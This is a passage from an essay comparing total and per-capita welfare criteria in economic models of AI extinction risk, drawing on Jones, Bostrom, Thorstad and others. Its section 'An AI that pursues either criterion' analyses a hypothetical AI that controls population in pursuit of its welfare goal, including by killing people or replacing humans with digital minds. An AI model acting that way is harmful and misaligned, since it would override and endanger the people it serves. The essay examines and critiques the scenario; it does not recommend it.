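In the earlier example, the birth rate is 1 percent, ρ is 2 percent, and the population is constant without AI. If AI only speeds up growth, the total and per-capita planners both accept a 4.9 percent risk at γ = 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the total planner accepts 29.0 percent, a planner with ν = ½ accepts 17.0 percent, and the per-capita planner still accepts 4.9 percent.

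The per-capita planner doesn't respond to a lower death rate because the average utility of each year stays the same. But someone who gets a second century of good life gains a great deal, and a criterion that gives this gain no value seems to leave out that person's interests. A defender could count better health and less grief as part of each year's utility. To justify a 29 percent risk, though, these would have to make the average year 34 percent better.

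The total planner doesn't value longer lives as such either. Suppose AI halves the birth rate along with the death rate. People live twice as long, but the population stays constant, and the total planner's break-even risk drops back to 4.9 percent. This planner values one life of 200 years the same as two consecutive lives of 100 years. The 29 percent figure reflects the extra people alive in each later year, who could equally well come from more births.

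A criterion can value longer lives directly by averaging utility over lives instead of over the people alive in a given year. It adds up the average lifetime utility of the people born in each year, across all birth years.

An example from Jones shows the difference. $N$ people are born each year, each lives for $LE$ years with constant utility, and the planner doesn't discount. Steady-state welfare is

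$$W = (1 - \delta)\, N \times LE \times u(c).$$

Doubling life expectancy ($LE$) justifies an extinction risk of up to 50 percent for a planner who maximizes total welfare. Jones uses this example to show that his results don't depend on permanently faster population growth, since the population doubles and then stops growing. But the total planner still accepts the risk because twice as many people are alive at any time. A planner who maximizes average welfare per life accepts the same risk because each life is twice as long, while one who maximizes average welfare per year of life accepts none.

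The next table again uses the model with discounting, γ = 2 and 10 percent growth. AI halves the death rate in every column, but the response of births differs between columns.

| Criterion | Same birth rate | Same number of births each year | Half the birth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 29.0% | 21.0% | 4.9% |
| Average per year | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Average per life | 21.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
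| Only people alive today | 21.6% | 21.6% | 21.6% |

In the middle column, the population rises gradually towards twice its present size. So Jones is right that mortality gains matter even without endless population growth, although the total planner's limit drops by 8 points. The result for the average per life is the same in every column because it does not depend on how many people are born. It is also close to what people alive today would accept for their own sake, since they gain from living longer whatever happens to births.

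### If AI leads to fewer births

Jones holds the birth rate fixed, but richer and longer-lived people might have fewer children or have them later. His formula can show how that would affect the choice.

Suppose AI lowers the birth rate from 1 to 0.5 percent and does not change the death rate. At γ = 2, total welfare is 272 with AI and 325 without it, so the total planner rejects AI even if it carries no extinction risk. The per-capita planner still adopts it at any risk below 4.9 percent.

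A much smaller fall in the birth rate is enough to change the total planner's decision. If the birth rate drops from 1 to 0.9 percent, the loss of people cancels the benefit of 10 percent growth. Under log utility, where being richer is worth more, the birth rate would have to fall to about 0.25 percent for this to happen.

These results assume that the fall in births lasts forever. With a one-time fall in population instead, the total planner at γ = 2 would refuse a safe AI that immediately made every later population at least 4.9 percent smaller. This threshold equals the break-even risk because, for this planner, losing a given share of people for certain reduces expected welfare as much as an equal probability of extinction.

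### Digital minds that count as people

Changes in births and deaths take generations to alter the population much. Digital minds could multiply it much faster, since copying software takes less time than raising a child. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many such minds the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could support.

Bostrom assumed that the supercluster has 10¹³ stars, that computers could extract 10⁴² operations per second from each star, and that a human brain needs 10¹⁷. Dividing the total computing power by the needs of one brain gives 10³⁸ minds at a time, or about 10³⁸ lives a century. For readers who doubt that software can be a person, he also calculated that the supercluster could hold 10²³ biological humans, with 10 billion around each star.

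Far smaller numbers are enough to greatly change Jones's results. Suppose AI adds nine digital minds for every human, all living as well as the humans do. At γ = 2 and an effective discount rate of 2 percent, the total planner's break-even risk rises from 4.9 to 90.5 percent. With 999 digital minds for every human, it rises to 99.9 percent. The per-capita planner's break-even risk stays at 4.9 percent in both cases.

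If the digital minds live less well than humans, the per-capita planner may want to keep them from existing. Adding nine such minds for every human, each with half a human's utility, would lower average utility by 45 percent. The per-capita planner would refuse this AI even if it were perfectly safe and left every human better off, while the total planner would accept an 83 percent risk of extinction to get it.

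Counting digital minds as people also changes what extinction means. In Jones's model, the years after every human has died score zero. But if digital minds survive and live well, those years don't score zero under either criterion. Bostrom defines existential risk to include the destruction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which covers digital descendants. A planner who counts digital minds has to distinguish human deaths from the end of everyone who counts, and the two could have very different probabilities.

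### When a larger population favours speed, and when delay

Bostrom concluded that someone who wants to maximize total welfare should put safety ahead of speed, even though a population of 10³⁸ seems to make speed urgent. By his estimates, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10²⁹ potential digital lives, or more than 10¹³ biological ones. Safety still comes first because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent of it, the same expected loss as one percentage point of extinction risk.

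This comparison requires almost no discounting. If nearly all the value comes after AI arrives, cutting risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about $0.01/r$ years, where $r$ is the effective discount rate. The delay is six months at 2 percent and ten years at 0.1 percent. For it to reach 10 million years, $r$ has to be about one billionth a year. Bostrom says his conclusion can hold with some discounting, but a delay of millions of years can't be justified at the rates in Jones's model.

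As before, AI carries a 2 percent extinction risk, and a planner can wait a year for safety work. The table shows the smallest reduction in risk that makes the wait worthwhile, this time for AIs that also change the population. The calculations use ρ = 2 percent, γ = 2 and a constant population without AI.

| What AI does besides raising growth to 10% | Per-capita | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the birth rate from 1% to 0.95% | 0.16 points | 0.11 points |
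| Nothing | 0.16 points | 0.16 points |
| Halves the death rate | 0.16 points | 0.62 points |
| Adds nine equally well-off digital minds per human | 0.16 points | 1.75 points |

Falling fertility makes the total planner more patient, while longer lives or digital minds make it less patient. In the last row, a year's delay is worthwhile only if that year's work removes almost all of the risk. But if ρ is 0.1 percent, the last entry drops from 1.75 to 0.09 points. So with a vast digital population, a total planner who discounts at ordinary rates prefers speed, but one who hardly discounts at all prefers delay.

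People alive today have their own reason to want AI developed quickly, because they may die before it can extend their lives. Bostrom noted this in 2003 when he discussed person-affecting views, on which morality is mainly about people who exist or will exist anyway. He later worked out the numbers in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which counts only people alive today and excludes digital minds and future generations.

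He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would cut their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is now or never, launching it raises life expectancy unless the risk of universal death exceeds $1 - 40/1400$, or 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Discounting future years at 3 percent a year lowers the 97 percent limit to 44 percent, because 1,400 expected years then have a present value of about 33 years, and 40 expected years have a present value of about 18.

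The option to wait changes the advice. Let $p_0$ be the risk today, $s$ the rate at which safety work reduces it, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ the death rates before and after AI. Without discounting, Bostrom finds that the best delay is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + s)}{m_0 - m_1}\right),$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With a 20 percent risk today, the formula gives these delays:

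| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

Waiting isn't worthwhile when progress is slow, and only a short wait is needed when progress is very fast. A 3 percent discount rate lengthens the 8-month delay to about 2.6 years because it gives less weight to the distant centuries of life that AI would add.

A planner who cares about the survival of humanity, rather than of the people now alive, would wait longer to launch AI. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching AI against the danger that something else destroys humanity first. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of surviving AI by a larger proportion than the year's other dangers lower it. Suppose the other dangers add up to 0.1 percent a year, and AI risk starts at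 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its level each year. The best delay is then 29 years, compared with 8 months for people alive today. Binder warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk than humanity should. Better safety techniques might therefore not reduce the overall risk, because such actors could respond by launching sooner.

Valuing a second century of life less than the first also makes people more cautious. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He takes a curvature of 0.26 for the value of life-years from health economics research. At that curvature, doubling a lifespan justifies a 40 percent risk of death, compared with 50 percent in Jones's example. On his "full cup" view, years beyond about 70 add little, and the best launch date is much later. He rejects this view,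 arguing that people today may value extra years less mainly because old age brings poor health.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests moving quickly until superintelligence is nearly ready, then pausing for months or a few years while researchers test the real system. He adds that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the paper's online discussion, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's describes the focus on existing people as one possible part of a fuller ethical view, without defending it as the correct view.

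### An AI that pursues either criterion

The planner in Jones's model takes births and deaths as given and chooses only whether to adopt AI. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that has a welfare criterion as its goal and enough power to control the population. They argue that an AI that maximizes total welfare would create as many people as possible with lives barely worth living, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. An AI that maximizes per-capita welfare would aim for a small population, and might use anything from birth control to killing to reach it.

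Both results require utility to depend on consumption per head, which falls when more people share the same output. In a fully automated economy, output barely depends on the number of workers, so the AI in effect divides a fixed total among however many people it chooses. Neither result follows from Growiec and Prettner's formulas, which put total consumption inside the utility function, so that an extra person takes nothing away from anyone else.

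With total consumption fixed at $C$, an AI that maximizes total welfare chooses $N$ to maximize $N u(C/N)$. It adds people until

$$u(c) = u'(c)\,c, \quad \text{or} \quad v(c) = 1.$$

At that point, the utility of one more life equals the utility that everyone else loses by sharing with the newcomer. How bad life would be depends on the utility function. With Jones's numbers and γ = 2, people would live on 29 percent of today's average American consumption, or about 11,400 dollars a year, and their utility would fall from 6 to 3.5. That is a large loss, but their lives would still be well worth living. Under log utility, they would live on about 270 dollars a year with a utility of 1. On Growiec and Prettner's scale with γ = 1.5, consumption would fall from 47,000 times subsistence to 2.25 times, which fits their description much better.

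Such an AI would also have a strong reason to replace biological people with digital ones, if it counted both. On Bostrom's estimates, the same stars could support 10¹⁵ times as many digital minds as humans.

An AI that maximizes per-capita welfare would benefit from reducing the population, because each person removed leaves more consumption for the rest. At γ = 2, halving today's population while keeping total consumption the same would raise average utility from 6 to 6.5. The gain shrinks with each further cut but never reaches zero, so the AI would keep reducing the population until almost nobody was left. It would stop short of extinction only because an empty world scores zero.

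If the AI averaged utility per year, it would have no objection to killing, which reduces the population faster than birth control. If it averaged utility per life, each early death would count as a loss, so it would have reason to reduce births instead.

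## Which population path should a model assume?

The calculations so far mostly let the population grow or shrink at one constant rate forever. This keeps the mathematics simple, because population change then only alters the discount rate, but demographers expect growth to give way to decline. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects a rise from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then a slow fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It gives an 80 percent chance that the population will peak this century, up from around 30 percent a decade earlier.

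These are still the latest UN projections. A new edition was due in 2026, but [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, a newsletter on international cooperation, reports that UN budget cuts have delayed it until 2027. The UN Population Division's website still presents the 2024 edition as its flagship report.

The UN's next population projections will probably be lower. *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026), a release from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, puts global fertility at 2.2 births per woman in 2025, barely above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable. China already has 9.6 million fewer people than the UN projected in 2024. In the UN's low-birth scenario, world population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100, though Wood Mackenzie doesn't expect a revision that extreme.

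### After 2100

Most projections stop at 2100, which is too early for a planner with a low discount rate. If population and utility stay constant, the years after 2100 account for about a tenth of the future's discounted value at a rate of 3 percent, but almost half at 1 percent.

Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, extend the UN's 2022 projections by following each generation as it ages, has children and dies. They assume that after 2100, fertility in every country moves gradually towards a common rate and life expectancy rises to 100 years. If the common rate is 1.66 births per woman, as in the United States in 2020, about 26 billion more people will ever be born, compared with about 120 billion born so far. If it is 1.2, as in East Asia, the population eventually halves every 40 years.

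Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, find that any long-run fertility rate from 1.0 to 1.8 leaves only 20 to 30 billion births to come, so the exact rate matters little to the total. They contrast this with the philosopher William MacAskill's scenario of 10 billion people living on Earth for 500 million years, or 50 million billion future lives. They note that MacAskill describes a possible future, whereas their own estimate assumes that people go on having families of a size that is already common.

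Fertility might recover, and the population would then settle at a size that depends on when the recovery starts. Spears and colleagues find that it would settle at about 8 billion if a return towards replacement fertility began in 2125, and at between 2 and 4 billion if the return began in 2175.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, considers two reasons to expect fertility to recover. Groups with large families might make up a growing share of humanity, or technology might make raising children easier. He doubts both, because fertility is falling in high-fertility groups too, and washing machines, disposable diapers and shorter working hours have not stopped the decline so far.

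Projections over several centuries deserve little confidence in either direction. Spears and colleagues note that in 2004 the UN projected a stable population of about 9 billion out to 2300. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), a news item from the Austrian research institute IIASA, describes new projections to 2300 by the demographer Samir KC. His central scenario ends at 4.2 billion people, and his four scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. Continued growth of 0.9 percent a year would give about 98 billion by then.

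### Putting a realistic path into the formulas

Suppose the population grows at rate $n$ for $T$ years and then stays flat. With constant utility, the total planner's loss from extinction, divided by the per-capita planner's, is

$$1 + \frac{n}{\rho - n}\left(1 - e^{-(\rho - n)T}\right).$$

If growth never stops, this becomes the earlier ratio ρ/(ρ − n). A population rise from 8.2 to 10.3 billion over 60 years gives $n$ = 0.38 percent and $T$ = 60. The table compares this path with endless growth and two paths of lasting decline. The first decline uses KC's central scenario, in which the population shrinks by an average of 0.43 percent a year between 2100 and 2300. The second follows the UN's low-birth scenario and continues its later rate of decline, about 0.51 percent a year, forever.

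| Population path | Ratio at ρ = 3% | Ratio at ρ = 1% | Ratio at ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 0.9% a year forever | 1.43 | 10 | Infinite |
| Rises to 10.3 billion, then stays flat | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| Rises to 10.3 billion, then falls 0.43% a year | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| UN low-birth scenario, with the decline continued | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

On the flat path, the ratio cannot exceed 10.3/8.2, or 1.26, however patient the planner is. The extreme results at low discount rates came from the assumption of endless growth. On either path of lasting decline, a very patient total planner loses much less from extinction than a per-capita planner, because patience gives more weight to distant centuries, when few people would be alive.

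A total planner who expects lasting population decline could stop discounting the future. On the third path, with ρ = 0, extinction would destroy a finite amount, about 357 present years. Koopmans found that a planner who weights by a growing population has to discount the future at a positive rate. With a shrinking population, only the per-capita planner's sum is infinite at ρ = 0 if humanity survives forever.

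The same paths also bring the two planners' decisions closer together. The next table sets ρ at 1 percent and again uses Jones's gamble, in which AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent.

| Planner and population path | Break-even risk, log utility | Break-even risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-capita, any path | 50.0% | 3.5% |
| Total, 0.9% growth forever | 75.5% | 0.5% |
| Total, 10.3 billion and then flat | 50.8% | 3.4% |
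| Total, 10.3 billion and then falling | 45.2% | 4.0% |
| Total, UN low-birth scenario continued | 42.6% | 4.3% |

If the population levels off, the two criteria give almost the same answer. They are also close at ρ = 3 percent, with break-even risks of 28.6 and 29.8 percent under log utility and 5.5 and 5.4 percent at γ = 2. A modeler who uses a constant growth rate for convenience would do better to choose zero than today's rate.

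These calculations hold economic growth fixed while the population changes, which may be wrong. Geruso and Spears argue that a much smaller population might not sustain a complex modern economy, and that a disaster a large population could survive might wipe out a small one. Both effects would matter to a per-capita planner. Suppose depopulation eventually stops ordinary growth. In the extreme case, growth without AI is zero from the start. If AI would still deliver 10 percent growth, the per-capita planner's break-even risk at γ = 2 and ρ = 1 percent rises from 3.5 to 13.2 percent. In this case, the population path's effect on growth matters far more than whether the planner uses total or per-capita welfare.

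### If other dangers remain

The size of the future also depends on how long humanity lasts. Thorstad accepts a broadly total view of welfare for the sake of argument, but objects to calculations that multiply a large population by an enormous number of years. Let $v$ be the value of one century and $r$ the chance of extinction in each century. If neither changes, the expected value of the future is

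$$v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = v\,\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

Several well-known estimates put the risk this century at 15 to 20 percent. If it stayed at 20 percent in every later century, the expected future would be only four centuries long, and MacAskill's figure of 50 million billion future lives would fall to 40 billion. At 0.1 percent per century, it would still be only about 10 trillion.

Continuing risk also limits the value of making this century safe. Removing all of this century's risk raises the expected value of the future from $v(1-r)/r$ to $v/r$, a gain of exactly $v$, or one century's worth of value. The gain is the same whether $r$ is 1 percent or 50 percent, because a higher risk means more danger to remove now but a shorter expected future to save.

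Thorstad applies this to Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate for a 250-billion-dollar biosecurity program that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by a relative 1 percent. If that risk is 2 percent per century, their method gives a cost of about 13 cents per life-year saved. Including other dangers, for a total risk of 20 percent per century, raises the cost to 50 dollars. If the program reduces the risk only in this century, the cost is 250 dollars, more than the roughly 100 dollars that Thorstad uses as a benchmark for good global health charities.

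The argument matters most for people who don't discount future welfare. In economic models of AI, time preference already reduces the weight of future welfare more than Thorstad's background risk does. A rate of 1 percent a year reduces the weight of welfare a century from now by 63 percent, compared with 20 percent for the extinction risk. The risk makes a large difference only where population growth nearly cancels time preference. With ρ = 1 percent and a population that grows 0.9 percent a year forever, it reduces the ratio between the two planners' losses from 10 to about 3.8.

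One reply is that the risk won't stay high. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils hypothesis and associates it with Ord. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one. With a constant population, the expected future is worth 800 centuries instead of four, and removing this century's risk is worth 200 centuries instead of one. If the dangerous period lasts five centuries, removing the first century's risk is still worth about 80. The reply therefore depends on the later risk being very low, but the dangerous period can last several centuries.

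Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer one reason that might happen. In their model, rich societies spend more and more on safety. Jones's dynamic model assumes an extreme version of the hypothesis, in which the only risk comes at the moment of adoption.

For a total planner, however, the value of a safe future also depends on how many people live in it. If the population shrinks by 0.43 percent a year from now on, the 800 centuries count for only as much as about 1.9 centuries at today's population. The per-capita planner still counts all 800. Under total welfare, then, lowering risk can't by itself restore a vast future if fertility stays below replacement.

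Settling other planets might keep the population growing. Thorstad examines a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which humanity spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, spending a million dollars to reduce extinction risk does more good than spending it on present needs if later extinction risk is below about 1.34 percent per century. When Thorstad assumes that settlers take a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving to the next star, about five light-years away, the threshold drops to 0.145 percent.

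Even Tarsney's settlers wouldn't produce the constant growth rate that the formulas assume. The volume of a sphere expanding at constant speed grows with the cube of time, so if the number of people follows the volume, growth slows to about 0.3 percent a year after 1,000 years and 0.03 percent after 10,000. (Thorstad leaves out digital populations, which could grow much faster for a time.)

### Would the population recover from a smaller catastrophe?

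The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 99 percent, because only extinction rules out all future generations. His argument assumes that the survivors' descendants eventually rebuild the population. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) accept undiscounted total welfare as the measure but question whether the population would recover.

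They imagine governments that divide a budget between different dangers in order to save as many people now alive as possible. For danger $i$, let $p_i(x_i)$ be its probability after spending $x_i$, let $s_i$ be the share of living people it would kill, and let $l_i$ be the share of all present and future lives it would prevent or end. A government that spends its budget well gets the same benefit from the last dollar spent on each danger:

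$$-p_i'(x_i)\, s_i = \lambda.$$

A donor who also cares about future people values one more dollar at $-p_i'(x_i)\, l_i$, which equals $\lambda\, l_i/s_i$. So the donor can rank dangers by the ratio of long-run to short-run losses. For extinction the ratio is 1, because both shares are 100 percent. If the population bounces back after smaller disasters, their ratio is below 1 and preventing extinction is the best use of the money. Whether it does bounce back depends on why people have children:

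| What determines fertility | After a disaster kills half of humanity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms about family size | Population stays half as large as it would have been | 1 |
| Limited natural resources (Malthus) | Population returns to its old limit | Below 1 |
| Parents' income and the cost of their time (Barro and Becker), with capital intact | Population falls even further behind | Above 1 |
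| The same, with half the capital also destroyed | Population stays half as large as it would have been | 1 |

In the Malthusian model, each survivor has more land and other resources, so survivors become richer and have more children until resources run short again. This is the only one of the three fertility models that clearly supports Parfit's assumption. But it also implies that permanently expanding resources would permanently raise the population, so saving lives is not the only good way to increase the number of future people.

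Robert Barro and Gary Becker assume that parents weigh children against their own consumption. If a disaster kills people but spares factories and houses, each survivor works with more capital and earns more. Parents can then afford more children, but they also give up more income for the time they spend raising them. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, greater affordability has the stronger effect when less than about 13 percent of people die, and the lost income does when more die. The ratio of long-run to initial population loss peaks at just under 2.4 for a disaster that kills 35 percent, which would leave the long-run population more than 80 percent smaller. Alexandrie and Eden treat this only as evidence that a ratio above 1 is possible.

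The last row of the table depends on less fragile assumptions. If a nuclear war kills half the people and destroys half the capital, capital per worker and wages stay the same. The survivors therefore have as many children as they would have had anyway, and the population in the model stays at half of what it would have been without the war.

To show that money could in principle buy such a gain, Alexandrie and Eden describe a program that saves a life for about 5,000 dollars and adds 40,000 dollars of capital to keep capital per person constant. Using an estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, they calculate that each 100 dollars would add about 275 billion lives over the long run, roughly a thousand times a published estimate for biosecurity. They warn against taking this figure literally. It holds only if one extra person today raises the population by the same proportion forever, however much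 the world changes.

The argument also holds only if governments have already balanced their spending across dangers. If they neglect extinction risk relative to ordinary disasters, the next dollar may still do more good when spent on extinction risk, even when both have a ratio of 1. Real spending is also hard to assign to one size of disaster. For example, better disease surveillance reduces the risk of both mild epidemics and the worst pandemics.

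Most of all, the result depends on the assumption that the planner maximizes total welfare. Suppose a disaster permanently halves the population but leaves the survivors as well off as before. The long-run loss is 50 percent for a total planner, 29 percent for a planner with ν = ½, and zero for a per-capita planner. Alexandrie and Eden's ratio for this disaster is 1, 0.59 and 0, respectively. The per-capita planner therefore treats extinction as a special kind of loss even if the population never recovers from smaller disasters, while the total planner does so only if it recovers.

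### The same comparison in climate economics

Climate economists have already tested both criteria on realistic population paths. In *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017) ran DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy, with discounted total welfare and then with the discounted sum of average welfare. They compared the social cost of carbon, the harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide, under the UN's high and low population scenarios.

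Moving from the low to the high population scenario raised the social cost of carbon in 2025 by 85 percent under total welfare but only 5 percent under per-capita welfare. Under total welfare, the choice of scenario mattered about as much as the choice among the discount rates that climate economists usually debate.

This finding carries over better to AI safety spending than to the decision to adopt AI. People today pay to reduce emissions, and most of the benefit goes to people who will live later, so a larger future population raises the benefit without raising the cost. Safety spending works the same way. At ρ = 1 percent, replacing the continued low-birth path with the flat one raises the total planner's loss from extinction by about half and leaves the per-capita planner's loss unchanged. In the adoption decision, a larger population increases both the gain from AI and the loss from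 extinction. The total planner's break-even risk therefore moves much less, from 42.6 to 50.8 percent under log utility and from 4.3 to 3.4 percent at γ = 2.

The version of DICE in that study did not include extinction risk. *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2020) presents a climate model in which warming can end humanity early, and uses a family of welfare functions that give more or less weight to the number of people. Both a preference for larger populations and low aversion to inequality favored the most ambitious climate policy, although the effect of inequality aversion reversed in some cases.

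The part about inequality aversion doesn't transfer to AI. This aversion works much like the curvature γ, and in Jones's model a low γ makes the planner accept more extinction risk. The two cases differ in who gives up consumption for safety. In the climate case, people today consume less to protect descendants who will probably be richer, and a planner with high γ is reluctant to ask that of them. In Jones's model, refusing AI mostly means that future people gain less additional wealth, which a planner with high γ hardly values.

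## Which criterion is easier to defend when extinction is possible?

Total welfare is easier to defend than the per-capita criterion used in economic models of AI risk. The per-capita criterion gives no weight to deaths that leave the survivors as well off as before, and it can favour a change that makes everyone worse off. Total welfare avoids both faults, but it has the well-known problem that it can favour enormous numbers of people whose lives are barely worth living. This problem doesn't arise when the population is the same with and without AI, but it becomes serious when AI can create digital minds.

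### The case for counting every life

Under the total welfare criterion, one more good life adds the same amount however many people already exist. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that this gives a simple account of why extinction would be bad: most of the loss consists of good lives that would never begin.

Total welfare also lets a planner ignore anyone whom a choice doesn't affect. If two policies differ only in what happens after 2100, the lives of people who died before then add the same amount to both totals and don't affect the comparison. Philosophers call this property separability. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) points out that separability and a few other plausible assumptions lead to a family of additive criteria. This family includes total welfare, as well as versions that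 give extra weight to the badly off or subtract a fixed amount for each person. The argument therefore supports adding welfare over averaging it, but doesn't favor total welfare over the other additive criteria.

Economic models don't treat all lives equally under either criterion, because time preference gives later lives less weight.

### The repugnant conclusion

If every good life makes the world better, enough lives barely worth living can outweigh any population of excellent ones. This is Parfit's repugnant conclusion. In Jones's units, 10 billion people living like the average American today, with a utility of 6, have a total utility of 60 billion. Seven trillion people with a utility of 0.01 have a total of 70 billion, so the total planner prefers the second world. At γ = 2, each of those seven trillion people would live on about 5,722 dollars a year, eight dollars above the point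 where utility falls to zero.

That zero point is too high. Many people live on less than 5,700 dollars a year, and the formula gives them negative utility, which implies that their lives are not worth living. Jones fitted the formula to average American consumption, and it becomes unreliable far below that level. (Under log utility, the zero point is about 99 dollars.) The per-capita planner uses the same formula, so this fault doesn't favour either criterion.

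The repugnant conclusion has no effect on Jones's main comparison, where the same number of people live with and without AI. But if the AI also creates 10,000 digital minds for every human, each with a utility of 0.01, a planner who maximizes total welfare would accept a 94 percent risk of extinction to get it, compared with 4.9 percent for an AI that only speeds up growth. Both figures assume γ = 2 and an effective discount rate of 2 percent.

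*The Sum of Averages* (Grill 2023) reviews the arguments of philosophers who accept the repugnant conclusion. One is that people have poor intuitions about very large numbers, so they fail to grasp how much good seven trillion small benefits add up to. But this argument would also cast doubt on the intuition that losing a vast human future would be a vast loss. Another argument is that a life barely worth living could be rich and varied, with almost enough pain to cancel the good, and that many of us may already live such lives.

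Another reply gives each life two scores, one for higher goods, such as autonomy and artistic creativity, and one for simple pleasures. The planner compares the totals for higher goods first and uses simple pleasures only to break ties. As Mogensen explains, a population with scores of (100, 0) is then better than any number of people with scores of (0, 1). This avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it doesn't fit Jones's model, where utility is a single number.

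Choosing human survival may mean choosing fewer good lives over more lives that are barely worth living. Mogensen reports that populations of land vertebrates have fallen by an average of 28 percent in forty years, partly because of human activity. Without humans, there might be far more wild animals. A total that includes them could favour human extinction if their lives are just worth living, but if their lives are mostly bad, the decline is a reason to prefer human survival. Economic models of AI risk leave this question out, and Growiec and Prettner describe their welfare perspective as "human-centric".

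### Two kinds of average

Average welfare describes how well people live, while a large total could come from a few happy people or many barely contented ones. Grill observes that we hope the people born in 2100 will live well, but don't usually hope that there will be many of them. Tarsney and colleagues reply that averaging doesn't capture this attitude very well. It implies that adding a person with a good life improves the world if their welfare is slightly above the average, but makes it worse if slightly below.

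There are also two ways to take the average. A timeless average covers everyone who ever lives, while economic models of AI risk take an average for each year and add up the yearly averages. To compare them, suppose that a billion people live in each of four periods, everyone lives for one period, and the planner doesn't discount. Alternatively, nobody in period 1 has children, and humanity ends after that period.

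| Utility in periods 1 to 4 | Timeless average if humanity survives | Timeless average if it ends early | Sum of period averages if humanity survives | Sum of period averages if it ends early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 8.5 | 10 | 34 | 10 |
| 10, 12, 12, 12 | 11.5 | 10 | 46 | 10 |

Early extinction lowers the sum of period averages whenever the lives it prevents are good. It leaves the timeless average unchanged in the first row and raises it in the second, where later generations are slightly worse off than the first generation.

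The timeless average also makes decisions about the future depend on the distant past. A new child raises the average only if the child's life is better than the average of all other lives, including those of ancient Egyptians. Parfit objected that research on ancient Egypt can't be relevant to whether people should have children now.

The same objection applies to a decision about AI. Suppose that people born from now on would have an average lifetime utility of $u_0$ without AI and $u_{AI}$ with it, and that their number is the same in both cases. Extinction would prevent all these births and leave $\bar a$, the average over everyone born so far. The break-even risk is then

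$$\delta^* = \frac{u_{AI} - u_0}{u_{AI} - \bar a}.$$

If $u_0$ is 8, $u_{AI}$ is 10 and past lives averaged 3, the planner accepts a risk of up to 28.6 percent. If historians discovered that past lives had averaged 5, the acceptable risk would rise to 40 percent. If the past average were 9, the planner would prefer extinction to a future without AI. With a sum of period averages, the break-even risk is 20 percent, however well people lived in the past.

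Maximizing average welfare can also favor creating people whose lives are worse than no life at all. Parfit imagined a world where most people suffer terribly and any children they have will suffer slightly less. Creating those children raises the average. The sum of period averages has the same problem within each period.

### Grill's answer to the objection about the past

Grill defends a version of the sum of averages as an ethical theory. It is the average-per-life criterion from the discussion of longer lives, without discounting:

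$$V = \sum_t a_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the average lifetime well-being of the people born in year $t$. Ancient Egyptians affect only the averages for their own years, so they have no bearing on whether anyone should have children today. A longer future is also better if lives are good, which makes extinction a loss.

Grill counts each life once, in its year of birth, so an early death can't improve the score by removing someone from later averages. That could happen if he counted a person's lifetime well-being in every year they live. In his example, one person lives for 80 years with a lifetime well-being of 90. Another either lives for 80 years with a lifetime well-being of 50 or dies at 70 with one of 48. The yearly averages add up to 5,600 if the second person lives to 80 and 5,730 if they die at 70, even though the early death is worse for them and benefits nobody.

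Counting lives by birth year would also change how AI models treat disasters short of extinction. Suppose a disaster kills half the people born in a given year when they are halfway through equally good lives. Average lifetime well-being for that birth year falls by a quarter, while average well-being among the people alive each year stays the same.

A year without births needs a separate rule, because it has no average. Grill gives such years a value of zero but thinks this would be odd for a brief gap in births while plenty of people are alive. He therefore averages over 31 years of births, centred on the year in question. This solves the problem of brief gaps but creates a small oddity after extinction, since the first 15 years without births would still have a positive score.

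Tarsney and colleagues argue that a version of the objection about ancient Egypt still applies. Someone in ancient Mesoamerica would have had to consider how well Egyptians of the same period were living, though neither people could have known of the other. If animals count, parents might have reason to avoid having a child in a year when swarms of cicadas hatch, because their happy child would then have less effect on the average.

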